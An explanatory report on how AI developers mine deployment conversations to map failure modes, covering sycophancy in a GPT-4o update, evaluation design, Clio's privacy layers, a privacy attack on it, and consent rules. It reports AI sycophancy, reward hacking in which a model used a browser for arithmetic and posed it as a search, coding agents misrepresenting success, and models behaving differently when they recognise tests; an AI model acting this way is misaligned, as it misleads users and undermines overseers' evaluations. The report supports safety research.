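# Using deployment usage data to map failure modes and train safer successor models

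## What usage data can show that tests before release cannot

Companies that run AI systems keep usage data, which includes what a person wrote, what the system answered, which tools it called and any feedback the person gave. Developers increasingly use this data to make later systems safer. They look through real conversations for recurring bad behaviour, describe each kind, estimate how common it is, and then train and test the next version against it. Most of the published work comes from OpenAI and Anthropic and concerns language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore hold a conversation, write code or operate other software.

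In 2025, OpenAI found a failure in a released model and trained a later model to reduce it. On 25 April the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on the Monday. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI called the behaviour sycophancy, meaning agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts warrant, and promised to test for it before future releases. For GPT-5, released that August, the company scored the model's answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the sycophancy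 score on a fixed set of test conversations was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. Both comparisons use the most recent GPT-4o rather than the withdrawn update, and OpenAI calls the live figures preliminary.

The April update changed OpenAI's post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves towards users after it has learned to predict text. In this stage, the model first imitates ideal answers written by people or by existing models. Then it writes its own answers to prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked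 beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The resulting candidate model (a successor that has finished training but has not yet been released to the public) did well on the company's prepared tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched it.

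A failure mode is a recurring way in which a model behaves badly, such as sycophancy, described well enough that someone else can recognise it. A risk pathway is the chain from a user's situation, through a trigger and the model's response, to a possible harm. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, gives an example. A ChatGPT user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the wording left it unclear whether the macro should clear some cells or remove whole rows. The model assumed whole rows and supplied code with no confirmation step or backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data had gone. At OpenAI, a judge model, which is a language model instructed to label or score another model's responses, flagged the conversation and diagnosed the mistake. Developers can keep such findings in a catalogue, a maintained list of failure modes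 with their triggers, severity and frequency. When they release a model, they report its safety tests in a document called a system card.

Companies also use the same logs to stop misuse by users as it happens. Automatic filters check incoming messages, and the company may block a request or close an account. Sheahan illustrates the difference between user misuse and model misbehaviour with a person who asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance fraud. If the person meant to deceive, OpenAI treats this as human misuse. Another use of the logs, product analytics, measures whether people like a service and how they use it. GPT-5, for instance, includes a router that sends each question to a faster or a slower model, and OpenAI keeps training it on signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. Such figures are weak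 evidence of safety, since the sycophantic update scored well on them in April 2025.

### Where tests written in advance fall short

Before a release, developers test the candidate model on prompts they write by hand, generate with another model, or pick from past conversations that caused trouble. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) find three weaknesses in these tests: they cover too little, their mix of prompts does not resemble real use, and models can often tell that they are being tested.

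What a test covers depends on what its designers thought to include. OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT before April 2025, but it had not turned their work into a release test. GPT-5.1 would open its browser tool to do arithmetic and then behave as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by a shortcut that does not achieve what the score was meant to measure. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misbehaviour of this kind in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 releases they studied, and it is hard to imagine a tester writing a prompt for it beforehand. Tests can also become too easy. By August 2025 OpenAI's recent models passed its standard test for disallowed content almost perfectly, so the company built a harder one.

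A failure rate on selected prompts is a poor guide to how often a model fails in use. OpenAI built that harder test around cases that its models were handling badly, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card, the August version of the model scored 0.653 on threatening harassment, where 1 would mean no unsafe answers, and the October version scored 0.706. Roughly a third of the test answers were therefore unsafe, but these scores don't measure the share among all of ChatGPT's answers on the subject.

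The rate of a failure in real use is the average of the model's failure rates in each kind of situation, weighted by each situation's share of traffic. A test set provides those failure rates but not the shares. In a hypothetical example, a model fails on 30% of a set of hard prompts, and prompts like these make up one message in 10,000. They account for 3 failures per 100,000 messages. A milder fault that appears in 1% of ordinary messages accounts for about 1,000, and a set of hard prompts might miss it.

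It is difficult to predict from such scores even whether a failure will become more or less common after a release. Williams and colleagues tested this with prompts that had tripped up earlier models. Among failures whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the scores predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. However, the comparison in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) rates targeted prompt sets as the better tool for harms that are severe but almost absent from ordinary traffic.

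The remaining weakness of tests before release is that models can recognize them. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could therefore pass. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

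Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, behaved when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. A developer therefore cannot correct a test score by assuming that the model behaved better than usual and lowering the score.

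A random sample of real conversations contains situations about as often as users bring them up, including ones no tester imagined, and it has few of the cues that let a model recognize a test. OpenAI now has candidate models answer such samples before release, a method it calls deployment simulation. Many of OpenAI's traditional tests also draw on real traffic, which avoids the problem of models recognizing the test, but they use selected conversations rather than a random sample.

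### What the logs leave out

A transcript doesn't record what happens after the conversation ends. The Excel case is known only because the user came back to complain. If the user had closed the window without complaining, the log would look as if the model had fulfilled the request. Effects on people other than the user are even harder to see. Sheahan describes a conversation in which ChatGPT gave a user step-by-step help with making a girl cry. The log didn't include her side of the story. The judge models were searching for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and this user had become anxious about whether the girl would reply.

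User approval can also mislead. People who enjoy flattery may click thumbs-up, and in the GPT-4o update those clicks probably made the model's flattery worse. The clicks accurately recorded users' approval, but OpenAI misinterpreted that approval, and more data of the same kind would not have corrected the mistake.

Some failures are too rare to find in usage data. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a little under a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A catastrophic failure would also show up in the logs only after it had happened.

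Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, build a general objection on this point. They imagine a system with *M* distinct situations that it handles wrongly. In each round, users run into one of the *M* at random, and if the fault is still there the developer repairs it with probability *p*. The expected number of rounds until every fault is gone is

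(*M* / *p*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*M*),

a version of what mathematicians call the coupon collector's problem. With 1,000 situations and repairs that always work, the total comes to about 7,500 rounds. The first 500 repairs take roughly 690 of those. The last repair alone takes 1,000, because only one round in a thousand brings that situation up. Real traffic is less even than this, which makes the rarest situations slower still to appear.

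Their remedy is to repair whole groups of related situations at once, so that the number of groups replaces *M* in the formula. They point to two crashes of the same automated driving system, one involving a parked firetruck in 2023 and the other a parked school bus in 2025. They think the developer would have prevented the later crash if it had asked what the firetruck had in common with other public service vehicles. This is more an illustration than evidence, because they infer that the developer patched the firetruck case from the absence of further reports of such crashes. The advantage also shrinks if failures have little in common, or if a broad repair succeeds far less often than a narrow one. Still, the argument gives a good reason to record failure modes and their triggers instead of a list of bad answers.

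Logs also come from people using the old model. A successor that can operate new tools will receive requests that nobody thought to send its predecessor, and old conversations may never provoke the failures that come with the new abilities. Williams and colleagues studied a series of fairly similar models, and they caution against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. Usage changes even without such a jump. In May 2025, OpenAI said that people had started to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. The company continues to combine methods, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing (deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour).

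### From failure reports to automated reading

The idea draws partly on the bug reports that software companies have long collected. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, asked paid online workers, standing in for users, to explain in a sentence why an image classifier for detecting eyeglasses had got a picture wrong. The classifier was over 99% accurate overall. Ten AI practitioners then explored the reports on a visual map and looked for patterns, and retraining on extra pictures of the kinds they identified improved the model. A single bug report can be enough to locate faulty code, but a machine-learning model leaves no comparable trace, so a developer needs many similar reports to tell a systematic failure from a one-off.

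In 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which it had trained largely on prompts that customers had submitted to earlier models. Hired labellers wrote good answers to some of the prompts and ranked the model's answers to others, and OpenAI used the rankings as the reward signal. OpenAI could see from the logs what people asked for, but it relied on the labellers to judge which answers were bad.

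A policy of learning through gradual release developed over the same years. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, from a small version in February to the full model in November, and later defended successive releases as a way for developers and society to learn from experience. The drawback is that the public is the first to encounter some failures. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the sycophantic update went out, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

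Studies of this kind were small when people had to read the conversations by hand. Since 2024, language models have done much of the reading, beginning with systems such as Anthropic's Clio, which groups very large numbers of conversations by topic. Finding failures is harder than sorting topics, and judge models became good enough at it only recently. Sheahan found that o1, an OpenAI model about a year old at the time of the study, was too weak, while GPT-5 was markedly better at finding real failures without raising false alarms. Outside the large developers, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. Inside OpenAI, where samples are far larger, Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who allow the company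 to use their data to improve its models.

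## Collecting conversations while protecting the people in them

Williams and colleagues drew the 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations they analysed from traffic that excluded several kinds of conversation, some to respect users' choices and some because the team's software could not process them. Other developers filter their logs too. If a failure happens mainly in the discarded traffic, the developer is unlikely to see it, catalogue it or test the next model for it.

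### Whose conversations reach the sample

A random sample of consumer chats comes closest to showing everyday use. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and classified one message from each. They excluded people who had opted out of training, gave their age as under 18 or used ChatGPT without logging in, along with deleted conversations and banned or deactivated accounts. These omissions are reasonable for a study of the economy, but a safety team using the same sample would miss teenagers, people who regretted a conversation enough to delete it, and people banned for their behaviour. Serious failures could well be more common in these groups.

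Even a perfect random sample describes only one product. Chatterji and colleagues classed 4.2% of ChatGPT messages as computer programming, whereas earlier research at Anthropic put the share at 33% of work-related conversations with its model Claude. The denominators differ, but Chatterji and colleagues think the two services also attract different users. Within ChatGPT, technical help fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. The researchers suggest that programming may have moved to coding agents and to the API, which lets other software send requests to a model. A team that studied only chat messages might have concluded that coding failures were becoming rare. OpenAI warns that its *Signals individual data*, a set of usage figures updated in October 2026, probably underrepresents business and technical use because it excludes company accounts and OpenAI's coding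 agent, Codex.

Williams and colleagues excluded company accounts, the API, Codex, OpenAI's own staff, Temporary Chats (which are kept out of the user's history), and any conversation with a file attached. They describe their failure rates as most representative of the conversations that remained. The sample therefore cannot include failures such as a model misreading an uploaded contract or a Codex agent deleting the wrong folder. People may also use Temporary Chats for the subjects they find most sensitive, though this is a guess.

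Such gaps can badly distort a measured failure rate. Suppose a failure occurs 10 times per 100,000 messages in the sample and 40 times per 100,000 in the 30% of traffic that the team discarded. The overall rate is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 per 100,000, nearly double what the team measured. A larger sample would not correct this, because it would still exclude the same traffic.

Sampling only users who allow training introduces a bias that is harder to judge. Sheahan names this permission as the condition for using ChatGPT conversations and lists no other exclusions. People who refuse may care more about privacy or talk about more private things. A company can check this only if its terms still let it study those people's conversations.

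Chats that users send in with a feedback button are convenient because the user has already pointed to a problem, but they overrepresent failures that people notice and feel strongly enough to report. The judge models in Sheahan's study also found failures that users seemed not to have noticed, which a feedback button would have missed. Using clicks of approval as a training signal carries a further danger, which OpenAI encountered in April 2025.

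Published studies often leave out business traffic. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) excludes business and API customers from its report of how people use Anthropic's models. Anthropic also analyses part of its API traffic for safety investigations and restricts the results to authorised staff, but these investigations leave out certain customers, including trusted organisations whose agreements provide for no retention. In June 2026 Anthropic narrowed this gap for its Mythos-class models and any later models with similar capabilities. To support its safety work, it now keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers them.

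Developers can also study their own staff's sessions. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex, sampled evenly from those for which the company had the full state of the code. This makes it possible to reconstruct what the agent was working on, which can rarely be done with a customer's files. But people who work at an AI company know how its models tend to behave and write unusual software, so their sessions are a poor guide to what happens when a novice gives the same agent access to a laptop.

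### Taking identities out of the text

De-identification means removing the details that connect a conversation to a person. Names, addresses and employers in the text are harder to remove than an account number, because people mention them in many different ways. Chatterji and colleagues removed such details from each message with Privacy Filter, an internal OpenAI tool based on a language model. Other models then sorted the messages into fixed categories, at most 333 of them. The researchers saw only the category labels and never the messages, even with the personal details removed.

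The researchers still had to give the classifiers the previous ten messages along with each new one, because some messages make no sense alone. In one of their invented examples, a user writes only "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers. To check the labels against human judgement, they used WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users had agreed to publication, because nobody was allowed to read the private ones.

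Removing names from a conversation may not make it anonymous, because a neighbour could still recognise someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and a recent lawsuit. Redaction can also remove evidence of the failure a team is looking for. For example, a filter that removes addresses will hide the fact that a model revealed a stranger's home address. And if the team later tests a candidate model on the redacted conversation, it may respond differently from its predecessor because the names are missing.

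Fixed labels protect people well, but analysts can use them only to answer questions someone thought of in advance. Anthropic designed its analysis system, Clio, to find patterns nobody had thought to ask about, without letting analysts read the conversations.

### How Clio works

Clio is short for "Claude insights and observations", and Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin and colleagues describe the steps that turn a large sample of conversations into a map of topics.

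First, the system extracts attributes, which Anthropic calls facets, from each conversation. A program can compute some of them directly, such as the number of messages. For others, a language model reads the conversation and answers a question, such as what the user wanted, in a sentence or two.

Next, Clio converts those short answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. It groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering method that places *k* centre points among them, assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the conversations and their centres. The analyst chooses *k*, and a larger *k* gives more and narrower groups.

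A language model then reads a sample of the short answers from each cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and brief description. There may be thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy through more clustering and prompting. For instance, "Writing assistance" might contain a cluster about writing dark comedy. Analysts explore the hierarchy on a zoomable map, where they can colour the clusters by another attribute, such as the share of conversations in which Claude refused.

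Four layers of protection are built into this process:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that describes each cluster has instructions to leave out private information too.
4. Another model reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

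Anthropic defines private information broadly enough to include anything that could identify a small group or organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

Tamkin and colleagues tested accuracy on 19,476 synthetic chats in several languages. They had divided broad categories into narrower ones and generated the chats from those, so they knew where each chat belonged. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, against 5% for random guessing. They also followed 5,000 real conversations through the four layers and found no private information in the resulting clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

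The accuracy figure comes from chats generated to fit one category each, which are easier to sort than real ones. Clio assigns each conversation to a single cluster, but Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. In the original manual checks, roughly 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description.

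The privacy result rests on few cases. If every cluster must contain at least 50 conversations, for example, 5,000 conversations can form at most 100 clusters. Finding no leak in 100 clusters is still consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test also used ordinary conversations, none of them written to defeat the protections.

### From topics to failures

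Clio began mainly as a way to study what people use Claude for and to detect misuse. When Anthropic uses it for enforcement, the company turns off the minimum cluster sizes (the second privacy layer) and the final check (the fourth), and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that employees have no access to raw conversations, but this promise covers the aggregate research, not the safety investigations.

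In one such investigation, Clio found a large group of near-identical requests for search-engine keywords, spread over many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Anthropic also ran Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because it doubted it had foreseen every risk.

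Clio has also found faults in Anthropic's safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often the company's automatic misuse filters had flagged its conversations. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The clusters where they disagreed pointed to errors in the filters, which flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, the filters flagged only 31% of the conversations. These findings depend on the model's ratings being correct, and some of the disagreements may be the model's mistakes.

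Analysts can use the same approach to search for misbehaviour by the model if they ask a suitable question, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point. Anthropic warns against taking the answers at face value, because a model that has to give an answer for every conversation will give one even without evidence. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a question about users' attitudes to running might lead the model to conclude that somebody asking for book recommendations dislikes running. A question about what Claude did wrong will likewise produce faults in conversations where there were none. The instructions for describing clusters make the problem worse by favouring clear statements of harm, so a correct but unhedged answer may end up in a cluster about overconfidence.

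Anthropic recommends including an option such as "nothing notable", or applying a separate classifier first and clustering only the conversations it flags. It also advises against using the size of an open-ended cluster to measure how common a behaviour is, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The published accuracy figures apply only to questions about topics. In the original study, Anthropic did not validate questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions, which matter most for a catalogue of failures.

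Privacy protection makes these mistakes harder to notice. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside research groups used Clio in spring 2026 without seeing any conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic's staff removed all the results of one question from the University of Oxford's data because they strongly suspected that its wording had misled the model.

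Clio's design prevents it from finding very rare failures, since a single extreme case will never form a cluster. It also cannot show that a behaviour is absent. It is most useful for deciding where to look. Someone with permission to read the relevant transcripts then has to confirm that a suspected failure is real.

### Why the protection has no formal guarantee

Two standards would let a company state precisely how much privacy it offers. K-anonymity requires every published record to look the same as at least *k* − 1 others. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what gets published. Tamkin and colleagues say either would be difficult to apply to Clio because its output is free text. Clio's minimum cluster size resembles k-anonymity, but the description of a large cluster could still include a detail from one conversation. This risk depends on how well several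 language models follow their instructions, which may change with each new version.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker can get past all four layers at once. They built a local copy of Clio and gave it real chats from WildChat mixed with synthetic medical ones, each mentioning a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease. They then added conversations of their own, written to make the summaries reveal what a chosen target had told the chatbot. An attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom could learn the disease in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when the attack produced an answer. The model that checks for private information failed to detect major leaks. On average, the attack worked on fewer targets when the system analysed more chats.

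Anthropic takes this kind of attack seriously but considers it impractical against the real system. It commissioned privacy specialists at Imperial College London to audit the data from its outside research programme, giving them two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits. They could not identify any user. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially as a result. The company also argues that an attacker planting conversations would not know when a study was collecting data or what question it was meant to answer. The planted conversations would also have to be selected by random sampling and get past a human review of every cluster.

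Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not properly test for their attack. They argue that outside researchers or their acquaintances could learn a study's design beforehand, and that malicious actors have reportedly already sent Claude very large numbers of conversations. They accept that an attacker might need to plant millions.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about the risk to any particular victim. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, a given conversation has only a one in a thousand chance of being included, however many others the attacker plants. But this protection depends on sampling and on the volume of traffic, so it would shrink if a company analysed all of its conversations, or all of those from a small product, as a team looking for rare failures would like to do. The attack also shows that the four layers can fail together, so it is wrong to multiply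 their separate failure rates and conclude that a leak is almost impossible.

### What differential privacy would add

Differential privacy replaces trust in the models with a mathematical limit. Let *M* be a procedure with some randomness in it that turns a set of conversations into published summaries. Let *x* and *x′* be two sets that differ by one conversation. *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every possible set of outputs *E*,

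Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

When ε is small, the published result is almost equally likely whether or not a particular conversation was in the data, so it reveals little about that conversation. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including the conversation can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. With ε = 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails. The limit holds whatever the other conversations contain, even if an attacker planted all of them.

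Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system at Google that summarises chatbot conversations with such a guarantee. It converts conversations into embeddings much as Clio does, and then adds random noise at three points. A noisy version of k-means finds the cluster centres. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any that seem too small. For each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts before selecting the most frequent. Another model writes the description from those keywords alone and never sees a conversation. The privacy costs add up, so the whole process satisfies

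(ε for clustering + ε for keywords + ε for sizes, δ for clustering)-differential privacy.

Urania's privacy protections make its descriptions less detailed than Clio's. Clio might describe a model that opens its browser to do arithmetic and then presents the result as if it came from a web search. Urania could offer at best a description based on words like "browser" and "calculation", and only if those words were on its list of about 200 keywords. The system can build that list from private conversations, but doing so uses more of the privacy allowance, and it selects only words that occur often enough. Unusual failures are therefore the most likely to be missed. Liu and colleagues report that Urania still extracts meaningful topics, and they regard it as a first step.

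Their guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for people with several conversations in the data. For someone with ten, the limit rises from e^ε to e^(10ε), or from about 2.7 to about 22,000 when ε = 1. A team can avoid this by sampling at most one conversation per person, though it then learns less from heavy users. The guarantee also covers only the published summaries, so it doesn't restrict employees who can open the logs.

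For mapping failures, differential privacy suits the figures and topic summaries that a company publishes. But people diagnosing a failure need to know what the model said, and the noise it adds is meant to hide that kind of detail. Their access has to depend on users' permission and internal controls.

### Permission to count and permission to train

A company can analyse conversations in aggregate without training a model on them, and users may accept one use but not the other. In 2024 Anthropic's policy allowed it to study aggregated and anonymised conversations, but the company did not train its models on them by default. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, it trained on chats only if its safety systems had flagged them, the user had reported them or the user had opted in.

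Anthropic changed that default in August 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asked users of the Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether the company could train on their conversations, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Existing users had until 8 October to choose, and after that they could not keep using Claude until they did. The change covered only new chats and resumed ones. It did not apply to business, government, education or API customers.

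Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* describes this as a move to an opt-out system. The policy wording that ConductAtlas quotes in *Anthropic Privacy Policy* supports that reading, since it permits training "unless you opt out". Anthropic presents it as a choice and has since described the users concerned as having opted in. Everyone did have to answer the question, but many people click through a pop-up without much thought, so a team should not treat their answer as strong evidence of what they want.

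The rules for consumer conversations now depend on what the user chose and on what happened in the chat:

| Conversation | Use in training | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| User allows training | Yes | Five years |
| User does not allow training | No, unless flagged or reported | 30 days |
| Flagged as breaking the usage policy | Possible even after an opt-out, for safety purposes | Up to two years, and safety scores up to seven |
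| Sent in as feedback | Possible even after an opt-out | Five years |

Anthropic says it never uses Incognito chats to improve Claude, even for users who allow training. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from training runs already under way or models already trained. Anthropic changed its privacy policy again in 2026 and says users can still control whether it uses their conversations to improve its models.

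The retention periods limit how far back a team can investigate a failure. If it recognises a new failure in June, it can search the chats of users who allow training as far back as the company has kept them. For everyone else, it can look back only to May. Any apparent rise in the failure over several years would therefore be based only on users who allow training.

OpenAI also lets users opt out of training (*Privacy designed with intelligence*), and its researchers have applied that choice to aggregate analysis. Chatterji and colleagues counted everyone's messages to measure ChatGPT's growth, but classified the content only for users who allowed training. In its 2026 research programme, Anthropic restricted the roughly 250,000 Claude Code conversations to users who had agreed to training, but gave no such condition for the roughly 500,000 from Claude.ai. Without that condition, the data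 covers more kinds of user, but people who refused training may still contribute to published statistics, which some of them might not expect.

Practice at other developers varies. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared 28 policy documents from six companies and concluded that all six train on users' chats. Microsoft, like OpenAI, offered a way to opt out. Google and Meta stated that they could use chats for training and gave no clear way to opt out. Amazon's written policies did not address training on chats, and only a notice in its chatbot mentioned that the company might use conversations to improve its AI models. These were the terms in 2025, and companies revise them often.

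### Legal limits on reuse

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data, and restricts the reuse of data collected for something else. Answering a user's question, measuring failure rates and training a successor are different purposes. Consent is one legal basis. Another is "legitimate interest", which requires the company to weigh its own aims against the interests of the people concerned, who have a right to object. Open Terms Archive notes that Anthropic's 2025 terms cite a legitimate interest in AI having a positive effect on society. The regulation gives extra protection to data about health, religion and sexuality, all of which people discuss with chatbots.

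These rules don't apply to data that is truly anonymous. To check whether its published data qualifies, Anthropic tests it against three criteria in draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators. The data must not contain any combination of details unique to one person, allow anyone to match it with information held elsewhere, or support a specific conclusion about an individual. Anthropic tests against the attacker described by the British regulator, a competent and motivated intruder who tries to identify somebody using public sources, and assumes that this intruder also has the best AI models available.

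A description of a cluster with hundreds of users may pass these tests, but a single transcript with the names removed probably will not, because a long personal story is usually unique to the person who told it. A company that keeps such transcripts as training examples or test prompts should therefore expect privacy law to still apply to them. Contracts with business customers may also forbid uses that the law permits.

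### What to record before sampling

A team needs to write these decisions down before it draws its sample, because many of them are impossible to reconstruct afterward. It should start with the population it wants to describe, then list every exclusion and how many conversations each one removes. It should also record the reason for each exclusion, since better software can restore conversations left out because they had attachments, but not those left out because the user refused.

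The unit of sampling needs the same care. Chatterji and colleagues picked one message from each conversation, while Williams and colleagues sampled evenly from all users' messages. If a dataset has ten conversations with one user message each and an eleventh with 90, the long conversation supplies 9% of the first kind of sample and 90% of the second. If a model becomes more sycophantic as a conversation goes on, the two samples will give very different estimates of how often it is sycophantic. Chatterji and colleagues also drew a sample by user, with at most six messages from each person, which prevents a few heavy users from dominating.

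The period that the conversations come from matters because usage and models both change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and one of the three groups in Anthropic's programme, needed to compare usage before and after the release of a new Claude model, so Anthropic chose a period that included the release. Williams and colleagues originally sampled from long periods and later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. A team should also note any change in the rate at which its logging system stores conversations, because it may have to correct for the change, as Chatterji and colleagues did.

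Each conversation then needs a record of what the company may do with it. The company may be allowed to count a conversation in a statistic but not to show it to an employee, put it in a test or train on it. The record should include the conversation's deletion deadline and be attached to every copy. Otherwise, a conversation that a user deleted in March could still be in a test set in December.

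Finally, the team should settle the wording of its questions to the models, the minimum cluster size, and the conditions for opening a transcript. In 2024, Anthropic sent suspicious clusters to a small number of designated staff, who could read the flagged conversations in a secure environment. A team looking for model failures needs a similar rule for conversations in which the user has done nothing wrong.

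## Finding failures that nobody was looking for

A team can search its sample of conversations in two ways. In a targeted search, a judge model checks each conversation for one known failure, such as the assistant claiming to be working in the background when it was not. In an open-ended search, the judge gets no list of failures and describes in its own words anything that went wrong. The team then clusters these descriptions, much as Clio clusters topics.

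A targeted search gives figures that a team can compare across months and models, because the question stays the same. An open-ended search can find failures that nobody has written a question for, but its clusters, like Clio's, are a poor basis for measuring trends. Williams and colleagues used both at OpenAI. They used an automated audit to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate review to check whether each suspected failure was new or belonged to a category that OpenAI already tracked. If it was new, the team would write instructions for a judge, freeze them and count the cases. OpenAI tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5 as the judge for all of them.

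An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret than a count. The audit of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour, which fits the team's prediction that none would occur in more than about one answer in 35,000. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But inferring that no such failure exists also requires assuming that the audit catches every kind of failure that appears ten times or more. The only evidence for this assumption is a retrospective test in which the audit picked out GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge was relatively common.

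### The user's reaction as a clue

Sheahan needed to narrow down millions of conversations without saying in advance what the failures would look like. Her January 2026 study starts from the idea that people react, knowingly or not, when a model fails to help them.

Judge models first looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, including those where the user gradually became discouraged but never complained. For each one, the judge considered whether a mistake by ChatGPT might have caused the change. If it found one, it explained the mistake, quoted the evidence and described the apparent effect on the user. Models then grouped these diagnoses and summarised the common themes. This analysis took place after the conversations had ended. OpenAI used mood only to choose which conversations to examine and did not train models to improve it, a sensible precaution given what training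 on users' approval had done to GPT-4o.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Sheahan gives this ratio but not the two rates behind it, and she doesn't say who or what identified the violations. If a judge model identified them after reading the user's complaints, part of the difference could come from judges finding fault more readily when a user is angry.

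Even if the ratio is accurate, most violations could be in conversations where mood doesn't worsen. Suppose mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The 5% would then contain just under a tenth of all violations. A team would find twice as many violations per conversation there as in the rest, but if it examined only those conversations, it would miss about nine-tenths of all violations.

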